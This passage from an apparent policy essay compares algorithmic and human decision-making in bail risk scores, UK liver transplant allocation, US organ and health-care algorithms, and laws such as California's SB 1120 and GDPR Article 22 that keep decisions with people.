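Many people would give a violent crime a higher weight than 2.9. That weight means demanding bail only from defendants with at least a 26% chance of committing a violent crime, and few defendants are that dangerous. Anyone who would demand bail at a 10% chance must think a violent crime is at least nine times as bad as needless bail, and for them the trial doesn't show that either the judge or the score is better. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score was clearly better.

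A false alarm in Dane County also doesn't always mean a long stay in jail. Some defendants pay the bail and go home the same day, while others can't pay and spend months in jail. The analysis counts each case as one false alarm, so someone who cares mainly about defendants who can't pay might want to weight cases by days spent in jail.

### Why New York and Wisconsin disagree

Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the PSA adds up a few points that a court clerk could work out by hand. The PSA's accuracy also varies by place. *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) found that in this South Dakota county it was poor at predicting missed court dates, fair at predicting new arrests, and less accurate for Native Americans than for white people. Still, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts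 crime better than older methods, because the available facts about a defendant are few and simple. A better algorithm may therefore explain less of the gap than it seems to.

The two studies also handled thresholds differently, which may matter more. In New York, the researchers set the algorithm to jail as many people as the judges did and tested whether it chose the right ones. In Dane County, the researchers used the existing decision table, which recommended bail far more often than the judge set it. A table that recommended bail for only the riskiest quarter of defendants would have raised fewer false alarms and might have matched the judge. The fault the trial found in the recommendations may have come from the county's threshold as much as from the PSA's predictions.

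The studies also counted different things. The New York algorithm mainly predicted missed court dates. When the Dane County analysis counted total errors, it gave equal weight to failing to predict misbehaviour and wrongly predicting it, which favours lenient decision-makers when misbehaviour is uncommon. The studies also covered different judges, working under different laws. Evidence that one algorithm beats New York's judges therefore doesn't show whether another would beat the judge in Dane County.

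### The same score in Utah

A newer trial shows how much the results depend on place. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paperwork, without a hearing. Whether they saw the PSA was again random. Here the judges were harsher than the score. The score's recommendation was release in about 65% of cases, but judges who hadn't seen it released only 18% of defendants without bail, compared with 24% for judges who had seen it.

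The subtraction from Dane County also works on the Utah figures. This is a rough calculation from the published counts, using arrests over two years:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail | 183 | 236 |
| Released and arrested again (misses) | 22 | 30 |
| Released and not arrested again | 161 | 206 |

Showing judges the score led to 45 fewer false alarms (needless bail) and 8 more misses (arrests for a new crime). Anyone who thinks a new arrest is less than about five times as bad as needless bail should see this as an improvement, and anyone who thinks it is ten times as bad should see it as a change for the worse. With so few extra misses, the true break-even ratio could easily be 3 or 15. But the Utah judges clearly had to choose between two harms, and they couldn't make that choice from the score alone.

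Imai and colleagues argue that risk scores measure the wrong thing. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but bail is useful only if it changes what happens. They divide defendants into four groups: people who would stay out of trouble with or without bail, people who would offend with or without it, people whom bail would stop from offending, and people whom it would push into offending, perhaps because they lost a job while in jail. Bail prevents crime only in the third group, but the Dane County analysis counts it as correct for anyone who would have misbehaved if released, including people who would have paid the bail and misbehaved anyway.

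Of the Utah defendants whom judges required to post bail despite a recommendation to release them, 14% to 15% were arrested again. Among all defendants, whether released or required to post bail, the rate was about 16% when judges had no score and 17% when they had one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the 8 extra misses may overstate how much crime the more lenient decisions caused.

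### When judges overrule the score

Judges, like doctors, often overrule good advice. In a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the rest did better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved violence or aggravating circumstances that the algorithm didn't consider. The worse ones were more likely to jail people from out of state, although an out-of-state address is a weak predictor of misbehavior. With only 62 judges, these explanations are tentative, but they suggest that a court would gain more from finding out which of its judges overrule well than from telling them all to follow the score or all to trust themselves.

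Judges can also overrule a score because of their values. Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing so that low-risk offenders could avoid prison. Young people tend to get high scores, since they reoffend more. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises research by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that judges were still lenient with the young and relied less on the scores over time. Public safety did not improve as hoped. Many people think that the young deserve less blame and a second chance, so these judges may have understood the risk and accepted it. Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. Judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the scores implied, even though nobody had asked them to consider race.

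Stevenson and Doleac also estimated, more tentatively, that if judges had always followed the scores, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. Virginia's legislature wanted roughly this outcome, so it could call the scores a success, while a critic who counts only crime would call them a failure.

Judges who decide without a risk score do not always study the individual carefully. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an old American study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with only two factors best described how three quarters of the participants decided. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reviews this work and suggests that simple rules may describe judges well because judges have many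 cases and little time.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. A meta-analysis of 22 studies found somewhat less imprisonment and reoffending where courts used the scores, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The review finds no sign that judges follow scores blindly, which had been a common fear among lawyers.

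### Equal treatment by which measure

Even people who agree on the weight of a miss can disagree about how errors should fall on different groups. Suppose a score has these results for two groups of 100 defendants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court if released | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Flagged and would miss court | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged but would return | 20 | 10 |

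In both groups, 60% of the people flagged would miss court, so a flag is equally reliable. The score also flags 75% of the people who would miss court in each group. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 60 people who would appear in group A, or 33%, and only 10 of the 80 in group B, or 12.5%. A designer could equalise these false alarm rates by using a higher threshold for group A, but then a flag would indicate a different likelihood of missing court in each group. When the groups miss court at different rates, no imperfect score can be equal on all three measures.

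The recorded rates may themselves be unfair. Police can arrest only people they find, so a heavily patrolled neighbourhood will show more new crimes than a lightly patrolled one where people behave the same. Missed court dates are more reliable because the court records them itself, which is a good reason to prefer them as an outcome measure, although most people worry more about violence than about missed hearings.

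### Who sets the weight

Each judge now decides how much weight to give a mistaken release, usually without stating it. Random assignment of cases to judges made the New York study possible, but it also meant that a defendant's freedom depended partly on which judge was on duty. Strict and lenient judges may honestly disagree about how bad a mistaken release is, but the resulting differences are hard to justify to two defendants who have the same record and get different results.

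A risk score moves some of this power to its designers, who decide which kinds of misbehaviour to predict and how to group the risks. The PSA's designers separated violent crime from other crime, which lets courts treat them differently. They left the threshold to each area's decision table, which is supposed to reflect local resources and values. A county has a fair claim to set the threshold, because its residents bear the effects of both crime and detention. But officials who write a table may see the task as technical and not realise that they are choosing how many people to detain needlessly.

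Local rules can also contain an odd, unstated weighting of errors. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* describes a bail schedule for minor offences, since replaced under a court decree, that tied release to whether defendants could pay and led to widespread detention of poor people. Such a rule gives almost no weight to false alarms, or needless detentions, when the defendant is poor.

A legislature could set the weight for a whole state, or at least limit what judges may consider, as New York's did. It is the most accountable of the four and can publicly debate how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime. It may also be the most biased towards detention. As D'Amour observes, misses and false alarms often harm different people. The victim of a crime can point to the judge who released the offender, and the case may reach the news. Someone jailed needlessly may know that they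 would have come back for trial, but they cannot prove it.

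## Liver transplants: a formula that replaced the clinicians' choice

A donated liver usually goes to one patient while everyone else on the waiting list keeps waiting, whereas a judge can release one defendant without jailing another. Choosing the best recipient for a liver therefore requires a view of what transplants are for, such as preventing the next death or adding as many years of life as possible.

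### From the centre's choice to a national ranking

Until 2018, each of the seven British liver transplant centres had its own zone of donor hospitals. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes how most livers from a zone went first to its centre, where doctors chose a recipient from among their own patients. They generally went by need, which they estimated with a formula based on a few blood tests, but they could depart from the formula when it didn't suit a patient.

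On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced a national scheme for allocating livers. For each liver, a computer ranks patients from all seven centres by a Transplant Benefit Score, and the highest-scoring patient gets the first offer. Under its current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a surgeon can turn down an offer but can't accept it for a different patient.

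NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 liver transplants between March 2018 and September 2025, of which 2,389, a little over a third, went to a patient chosen by score. The score applies only to livers from donors whose brains have died, and super-urgent patients and several other groups have priority for these. When a donor's heart has stopped, the liver still goes to the local centre, which picks the recipient. A random draw sends one in ten of the livers that reach the main adult list to people with less common problems, such as unbearable itching. The scheme ranks these people by waiting time.

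### Days of life within five years

The score combines two predictions, one of how long the patient would live with this particular liver and one of how long they would live without a transplant. The current version uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests and any tumours, and 6 about the donor. Older descriptions give 21 and 7. Both predictions stop at five years:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

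Suppose a patient who gets the liver has an 85% chance of living at least five years (1,826 days) and a 15% chance of dying after one year. The patient's expected survival over those five years with the liver is 0.85 × 1,826 + 0.15 × 365, or about 1,607 days. If the same patient would live 500 days on average without a transplant, the score is 1,107. A patient who would die at once without the liver would score 1,607.

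The five-year limit greatly affects how the score compares people of different ages. The two patients below are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple, we assume their doctors know exactly how long each would live.

| Years | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Life with a transplant | 35 | 15 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 32 | 14 |
| Gain counted with a 5-year limit | 2 | 4 |
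| Gain counted with a 10-year limit | 7 | 9 |
| Gain counted with a 20-year limit | 17 | 14 |

The younger patient would gain 32 years and the older patient 14. Under the five-year limit, only 2 of the younger patient's years count, compared with 4 of the older patient's, so the younger patient gets half the score. The younger patient would come first only if the limit were longer than 17 years.

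There is still a good argument for treating the older patient first. If a second liver arrives in two years, the younger patient will still be alive to receive it, and the two transplants together will add about 46 years of life. Treating the younger patient first would add only 32 years, because the older patient would die before the second liver arrived. But this works only if the younger patient's turn comes. New patients keep joining the list, and if enough of them are closer to death, the younger patient may not get a liver until nearly dead, or may become too ill for surgery.

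### Who chose the measure

In November 2013 a working unit of transplant specialists began comparing ways to offer livers. It was told to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. People within the transplant service set these aims before the statisticians compared any systems.

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes the three options as need, utility and benefit. Need prioritises the sickest patient, utility the patient who would live longest after the transplant, and benefit the patient whose life the transplant would extend the most. In the example, the 60-year-old would come first under need, and the 30-year-old under utility or lifetime benefit. The statisticians simulated the options on past patients and compared the results with what the centres had done. Benefit gave the best results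 for deaths and years of life combined, and the unit recommended it in November 2014.

Patients had some say, since the service discussed the principles at annual meetings with patient groups. In 2015 one group warned that a five-year limit would understate what younger people gain. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, quote the warning and point out that the service still kept the limit in 2018 and when it revised the score in 2022. The developers had chosen five years because they had no data for longer periods. They were therefore using five-year survival to estimate the years of life a transplant adds, and it is a poor measure of that for anyone likely to live much longer than five years.

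### Deaths on the waiting list

In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant promised more years of life from each liver and fewer deaths among people waiting. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that patients lived longer after joining it. Survival after the operation did not get worse. Several of the researchers had helped develop the scheme, but it is hard to misjudge whether deaths fell.

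Later figures are less impressive. Before the change, 10% to 11% of newly listed adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since then the yearly share has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic probably explains some of the variation, because four of the seven centres closed to adult transplants for a time. The supply of livers also affects the share. Of the patients who joined the list in 2023–24, 61% had a transplant within a year, close to the bottom of the range since 2018.

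It is also unclear how much of the early improvement came from the score, because Britain adopted the score and a national list on the same day. A national list alone would help very sick patients in regions with few donors. The simulations suggest that the score helped, but the service never tested a national list with doctors choosing the patient.

### Younger patients

BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap later widened to 156 days. One patient, 31-year-old Sarah Meredith, who had a rare complication of cystic fibrosis, had been on the list since July 2021.

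Some of this gap could result from treating the sickest first, if older patients are sicker. Researchers tested this by calculating scores for 1,808 people assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh, using synthetic data for some details. The table shows the median score for each age group.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (British scale) | 56 | 56 |
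| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Predicted days alive without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill on the British, American and European scales, but the older group's score was almost twice as high. Nearly all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days, because most patients of any age survive most of the five years. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that a score meant to measure benefit mostly measures need. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes the Edinburgh study's finding that some older patients who weren't ill enough to qualify for the waiting list would have outranked many younger people with very severe disease.

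Older people may die sooner than younger people with the same blood tests. If so, giving them more of the livers prevents deaths. Death rates on the waiting list did become more equal across ages after 2018. But the prediction may also be wrong. Once a patient has a transplant, nobody can find out how long they would have lived without it, which is the selective labels problem again. If doctors in the old system gave livers early to the young patients they were most worried about, the young patients left in the waiting-list data would have been the healthier ones, and the data would understate the risk to young patients.

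### Patients with cancer

The other problem concerned hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer", and nothing else, raised the predicted survival without a transplant, which made no medical sense. The higher prediction lowered the patient's score, and in the first three years, excluding the pandemic pause, patients with this cancer rarely got a liver through the scheme.

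The developers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, using different data. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. They compare this with a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld the treatment that had kept them safe.

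Defenders of the liver score reply that young people with cancer often have stable livers, and that an early transplant can go badly because the cancer returns. These points could justify a lower priority for some patients with cancer, but not a prediction that a tumour will lengthen somebody's life.

The service's own monitoring committee had noticed the shortage of offers. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2020 NHS Blood and Transplant paper for its liver advisers, recorded the concern. The service began using new estimates on 4 October 2022. In May 2023, in the model for patients without cancer, it also stopped giving weight to whether someone was already in hospital. In April 2025 the seven patient groups were still asking whether the cancer correction had worked.

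### Contesting a score

Meredith found out about the score by accident. According to a *Financial Times* investigation that Narayanan and colleagues describe, her doctors knew little about it, and the health service repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand the explanation. She eventually found a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, which showed how much her age counted against her. The score couldn't be overridden by doctors or appealed by patients. A national panel does hear appeals from people refused a place on the waiting list, but a successful appeal doesn't improve a patient's ranking.

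Some patients got a transplant outside the scoring system because centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often starts in early adulthood, calls this a lifeline for some of them. Doctors who disagreed with the formula could therefore help a young patient, but often only with a riskier organ, since these livers are about twice as likely to fail.

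The service replied to the BBC that it must prevent deaths on the waiting list and therefore help those most in need. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, added that any change that favours one group will disadvantage another. That is true as long as livers are scarce, but it applies equally to the 2018 change, which disadvantaged younger patients.

In 2025 a committee reviewed the scheme and surveyed patients, families and staff. The September draft proposed a simpler score based on need, an appeals process and a calculator that anyone can use, and advised against using age "as an unadjusted variable". PSC Support welcomed those first three proposals in its response, *NLOS*. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete, but gave no date for replacing the score. Manas also announced that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the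 researchers who had criticised the score, would lead the work of implementing the review.

Removing age from the formula would be easy to defend in public, but it wouldn't give younger patients credit for the extra decades. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same test results would rank equally. Narayanan and colleagues prefer either collecting better data or adjusting the ranking until the ages of recipients match what society thinks fair. The second option requires somebody to state what that is, and that decision currently rests with senior staff at NHS Blood and Transplant.

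The draft also proposed counting quality of life, which the present score leaves out. One patient told the charities they had waited over three years and spent the later part too ill to do anything but sleep on the sofa. If a year on the list counts as half a year of healthy life, the invented 30-year-old's gain within the five-year limit rises from 2 years to 3.5 and the 60-year-old's from 4 to 4.5, so the gap shrinks from 2 years to 1. But the same adjustment could lower the priority of a disabled patient whose disability would remain after the transplant.

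### American kidneys: the same subtraction over a lifetime

The United States publicly debated a similar formula for kidneys. By law, donated organs there are a national resource that nobody may sell, and a national transplant network writes the rules for allocating them. Until 2014, kidneys from dead donors went mainly to whoever had waited longest. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how that rule changed.

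In 2007 the network's kidney committee presented a formula called "life years from transplant" at a public meeting in Dallas. It subtracted a patient's expected life on dialysis from their expected life with a new kidney, and it counted a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year with a working transplant. The calculation was nearly the same as the British liver score, but without the five-year limit, so it would have had the opposite effect, moving kidneys from older patients to younger ones.

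Older patients objected that they would lose their place after years of waiting. Others said that a formula based on life expectancy rewards people who were already healthier, and often richer. The committee then proposed a compromise that would give most kidneys to people within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal civil rights officials doubted that this was legal under age discrimination law, and the committee dropped it.

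The rules that took effect in December 2014 use predicted survival to allocate only some kidneys. The best 20% go first to the 20% of adults expected to live longest after a transplant, as estimated from age, time on dialysis, diabetes and earlier transplants. Most of the rest still go largely by waiting time, with extra priority for patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys. Waiting time now counts from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joins the list years later. This change especially helped Black patients, because they had tended to join the list late.

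A committee that cared only about years of life would have kept the first formula. The public process produced a rule that gives up some of those years so that older patients keep a reasonable chance of a transplant. The network's statisticians helped by simulating who would gain and lose under each proposal, which let people argue about results they understood. But the redesign took about ten years, and as Narayanan and colleagues note, a far worse system stayed in use throughout. People who can travel to a hearing and speak at it also aren't typical of people on dialysis.

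### Asking the public for weights

The network has since asked the public about its priorities more directly. Before rewriting its lung rules, and again for kidneys in 2022, it invited patients, families, donors' relatives and professionals to compare criteria two at a time and say which mattered more, and by how much. If someone says that urgency matters twice as much as survival after the transplant and four times as much as whether the patient is a child, their weights are in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. The network combines everyone's answers, and a committee considers them when it sets the final weights.

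In the lung rules that took effect in March 2023, the risk of dying while waiting and expected survival after the transplant each account for 25% of the points. Being under 18 accounts for 20%. The rest depends on how hard a patient is to match, whether they have donated an organ, and how far the lungs must travel. The rules now consider survival over the five years after the transplant, while the old formula considered only the first year.

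This gives the public more influence over the weights than the British consultation on self-driving cars did, and unlike in the Moral Machine, respondents judge general criteria instead of individual victims. But they may not realise what their weights will do. The British liver score formally counts survival with and without a transplant equally, yet survival with a transplant hardly affects the ranking because it is so similar for everybody. A criterion could likewise carry 25% of the points and barely affect who gets the organ. Showing respondents which patients their answers would move up or down the ranking would better test whether they meant those answers.

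### Predicting cost instead of need

Most people in these disputes agreed that the formulas should predict survival, but they disagreed about how long a period to count and whom to favour. Sometimes designers choose to predict something else. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known example, a commercial program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The program was meant to find people with serious health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost, because insurers record costs for everyone and sick people usually cost more.

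The researchers had the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the cutoff for the top 3%, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The program correctly predicted that less money would be spent on them, and the hospital treated this as a sign that they were healthier.

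Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses already on record, which a program would have to predict, so no program could be expected to do quite as well. The researchers therefore also trained their own models on the hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

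A hospital that checked only whether the cost predictions were accurate would have found nothing wrong. Better predictions wouldn't have helped, because the lower spending on Black patients was real. When a system is designed around a badly chosen measure, making it more accurate may only improve its results on that measure.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a combination of health and cost. This cut the excess of chronic illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%. The fix was easier than repairing the liver score because everybody already agreed that the extra care was for people who were ill. But a count of chronic illnesses is also a stand-in measure. It leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, and the sickest patients aren't always the ones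 an extra nurse can help most.

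## Laws that keep a decision with a person whatever the outcomes

Anyone who chooses a decision-maker by its results has to be ready to switch when the results change. Some laws prevent that switch by reserving a kind of decision for a person, even if every study showed better results from a machine. Companies can adopt similar rules. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026).

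A prominent American example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), known as the Physicians Make Decisions Act. It applies when a health insurer refuses to pay for care it considers medically unnecessary. Insurers make these decisions before treatment (prior authorization) or when the bill arrives.

### What California requires

Under the Act, software must not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The insurer must give clear reasons for a refusal, describe the criteria it used and explain how to complain. It must also give the treating doctor the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible.

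California already allowed only clinicians to issue refusals. The Act makes clear that software can't replace them, and it sets conditions for software that assists them. The software must not rely solely on data about groups, regulators may inspect it, and insurers must periodically review its results. It also must not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to a patient. Few tools could meet that condition literally, because any tool that influences refusals will sometimes contribute to a wrong one.

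The Act is stricter about refusals than about approvals. One sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity for a clinician, but it refers back to a clause that covers only refusals and changes, so software can probably approve a request by itself. This difference makes sense even if only outcomes matter. If one wrongful refusal is as bad as four wrongful approvals, a reviewer who can only turn refusals into approvals reduces expected loss when more than one in five of the refusals they overturn were wrong. Even a mediocre reviewer should meet that threshold, so review should help if it doesn't delay care for long.

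### What legislators knew

In his office's *Assembly Committee Unanimously Approves the Physicians Make Decisions Act*, Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote the bill, argued that an algorithm can make mistakes because it doesn't fully know a patient's history. That is a claim about outcomes. He also argued that AI "should not be the final say", which no study of accuracy could refute.

The evidence on outcomes was thin. In *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis for a July hearing, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that AI can make decisions with an accuracy that "vastly exceeds human capabilities". They then described what could go wrong, citing two tools that did not decide insurance claims: the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk, and a calculator that predicted a lower chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean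 for Black and Latino patients, which led doctors to perform more caesareans on them.

The main evidence about refusals themselves was a lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to stop paying for rehabilitation that patients still needed. The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the federal insurance programme for people who are over 65 or disabled. Federal rules govern those plans, so the California law would probably not have protected the patients. The staff also quoted a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress, who wanted to ban AI from coverage refusals until the tools had been systematically reviewed.

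The analysis does not compare how often software and clinicians wrongly refuse care. Such figures would have been hard to get, because insurers hold the records and nobody learns whether a treatment would have helped a patient who went without it (the selective labels problem). Waiting for a good comparison might have taken years. But the state Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 without evidence that clinicians refuse care more accurately than software does.

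The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 doctors, sponsored the bill. Its members gain when insurers find it harder to refuse care that doctors order. Insurers' associations replied that insurers never relied on such tools alone. They objected mainly to a requirement that reviewers come from the same or a similar specialty as the treating doctor, which they expected to raise costs. The final Act requires only that reviewers be competent.

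### Other states and Medicare

RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed laws in 2026 on how insurers may use AI in coverage decisions, bringing the total to more than a dozen. Most require a clinician to make the final decision on refusals. Washington also requires yearly reports on refusals in which AI played a part, and Maryland's insurance commissioner will receive quarterly figures and can investigate a sharp rise. These data could eventually provide the comparison that California's legislators lacked, if states also record which refusals turned out to be wrong. Golvala's *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (2026) reports that Connecticut announced AI rules in September for the plans that cover its own employees.

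States have begun to restrict AI in treatment as well as insurance. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reports that legislatures and regulators have limited healthcare providers' use of AI to make clinical decisions autonomously. A clinic in such a state might not be allowed to let AI decide alone, even if a trial had shown that patients did better when it did.

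The insurance laws don't protect many of the people they seem to cover. Many American employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process claims. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that a federal law, ERISA, exempts most of these plans from state insurance rules, and that most workers with employer coverage are in plans of this kind. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but regulators have not explained what that means when software does the reviewing. Even patients who win in court may gain little, because ERISA's remedies are notoriously limited, as Monahan (2026) points out in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*.

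Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a health professional to review refusals based on medical necessity. Many private insurers pledged in 2025 to do the same. Less than a year later, some declined to sign an update of the pledge, according to *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026).

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws and has brought AI into traditional Medicare, which had largely avoided prior authorization. Since January 2026, six technology companies have reviewed requests for selected treatments in six states under a pilot called WISeR. The pilot is meant to save money and protect patients from unnecessary care. It is due to end in December 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025).

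Medicare officials told Bloomberg Government that licensed clinicians would also finalise every refusal under WISeR (*Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*). That safeguard doesn't help patients whose requests are approved late. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who spent 10 hours on the road to get one of his regular injections for back pain because he unexpectedly needed approval first.

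Congress has not stopped the pilot. A House committee took a step towards blocking it in June (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*), but in July senators voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it (U.S. Senate, 2026, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*). In a letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), members of Congress also asked Medicare for each state's figures on approvals, refusals, waiting times and appeals. Those figures would help show whether the pilot works, regardless of who signs the refusals.

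### A signature in 1.2 seconds

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* that most of the state laws require a person to approve the software's decision without specifying how much review is enough. Over time, he adds, people tend to get lazy and sign whatever the computer suggests.

A doctor can sign off on a decision with almost no review. Reporters at ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that doctors at the insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out the claims, and the doctors could refuse them without opening the patient's file. One doctor refused about 60,000 in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed.

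Cigna (2023) replied that the software only matched billing codes for common, fairly cheap procedures, that it wasn't AI, and that patients had already received the care. Refusing payment after treatment is less harmful than refusing it beforehand, although some patients still got an unexpected bill. Whether the software counts as AI matters less, because California's Act covers any "algorithm, or other software tool". A doctor who never opens the file can't consider the patient's history, so the Act seems to forbid this practice. But an inspector would have to check how long reviewers take, and the California Department of Insurance's guidance on the Act, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload.

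Doctors need 100 hours to sign 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each, but would need 20,000 hours at four minutes each, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months. If a doctor costs the insurer $150 an hour, the cost of a refusal rises from 5 cents to $10, and contesting a small claim is no longer worthwhile. A real review can therefore reduce refusals even if the reviewer never changes a decision. The remedy is crude because it discourages justified refusals as much as wrongful ones.

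In early 2022, Cigna's target for a prior authorization was four minutes. The company's medical directors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time, according to an article republished by PNHP, a group of American doctors who campaign for public insurance.

Early figures from WISeR suggest that physician review can change many decisions. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, and 84% after a physician reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that had failed the first check. If the first check alone had decided, about 38% of requests would have been refused instead of 16%. These figures cover only a short period in one state, and they don't show that the physicians were right. The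 physicians may also have seen documents that were missing the first time.

The Cigna case is consistent with the experiments in which doctors overruled AI too often, because most of those doctors had formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's, and they had no quota to meet. A reviewer who sees only a list of proposed refusals has no opinion to defend. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking expected of them. Green also warned that a promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems.

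Regulators could test whether reviewers pay attention by slipping into the queue requests that plainly deserve approval. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to scans of real bags.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, has a broader rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right covers loans, jobs and public benefits as well as insurance, and it applies however accurate the system is.

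A fully automated decision is lawful under three exceptions: it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that companies could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

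Companies can try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who does nothing. Guidelines from European data protection authorities therefore require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the judges found the review little more than symbolic.

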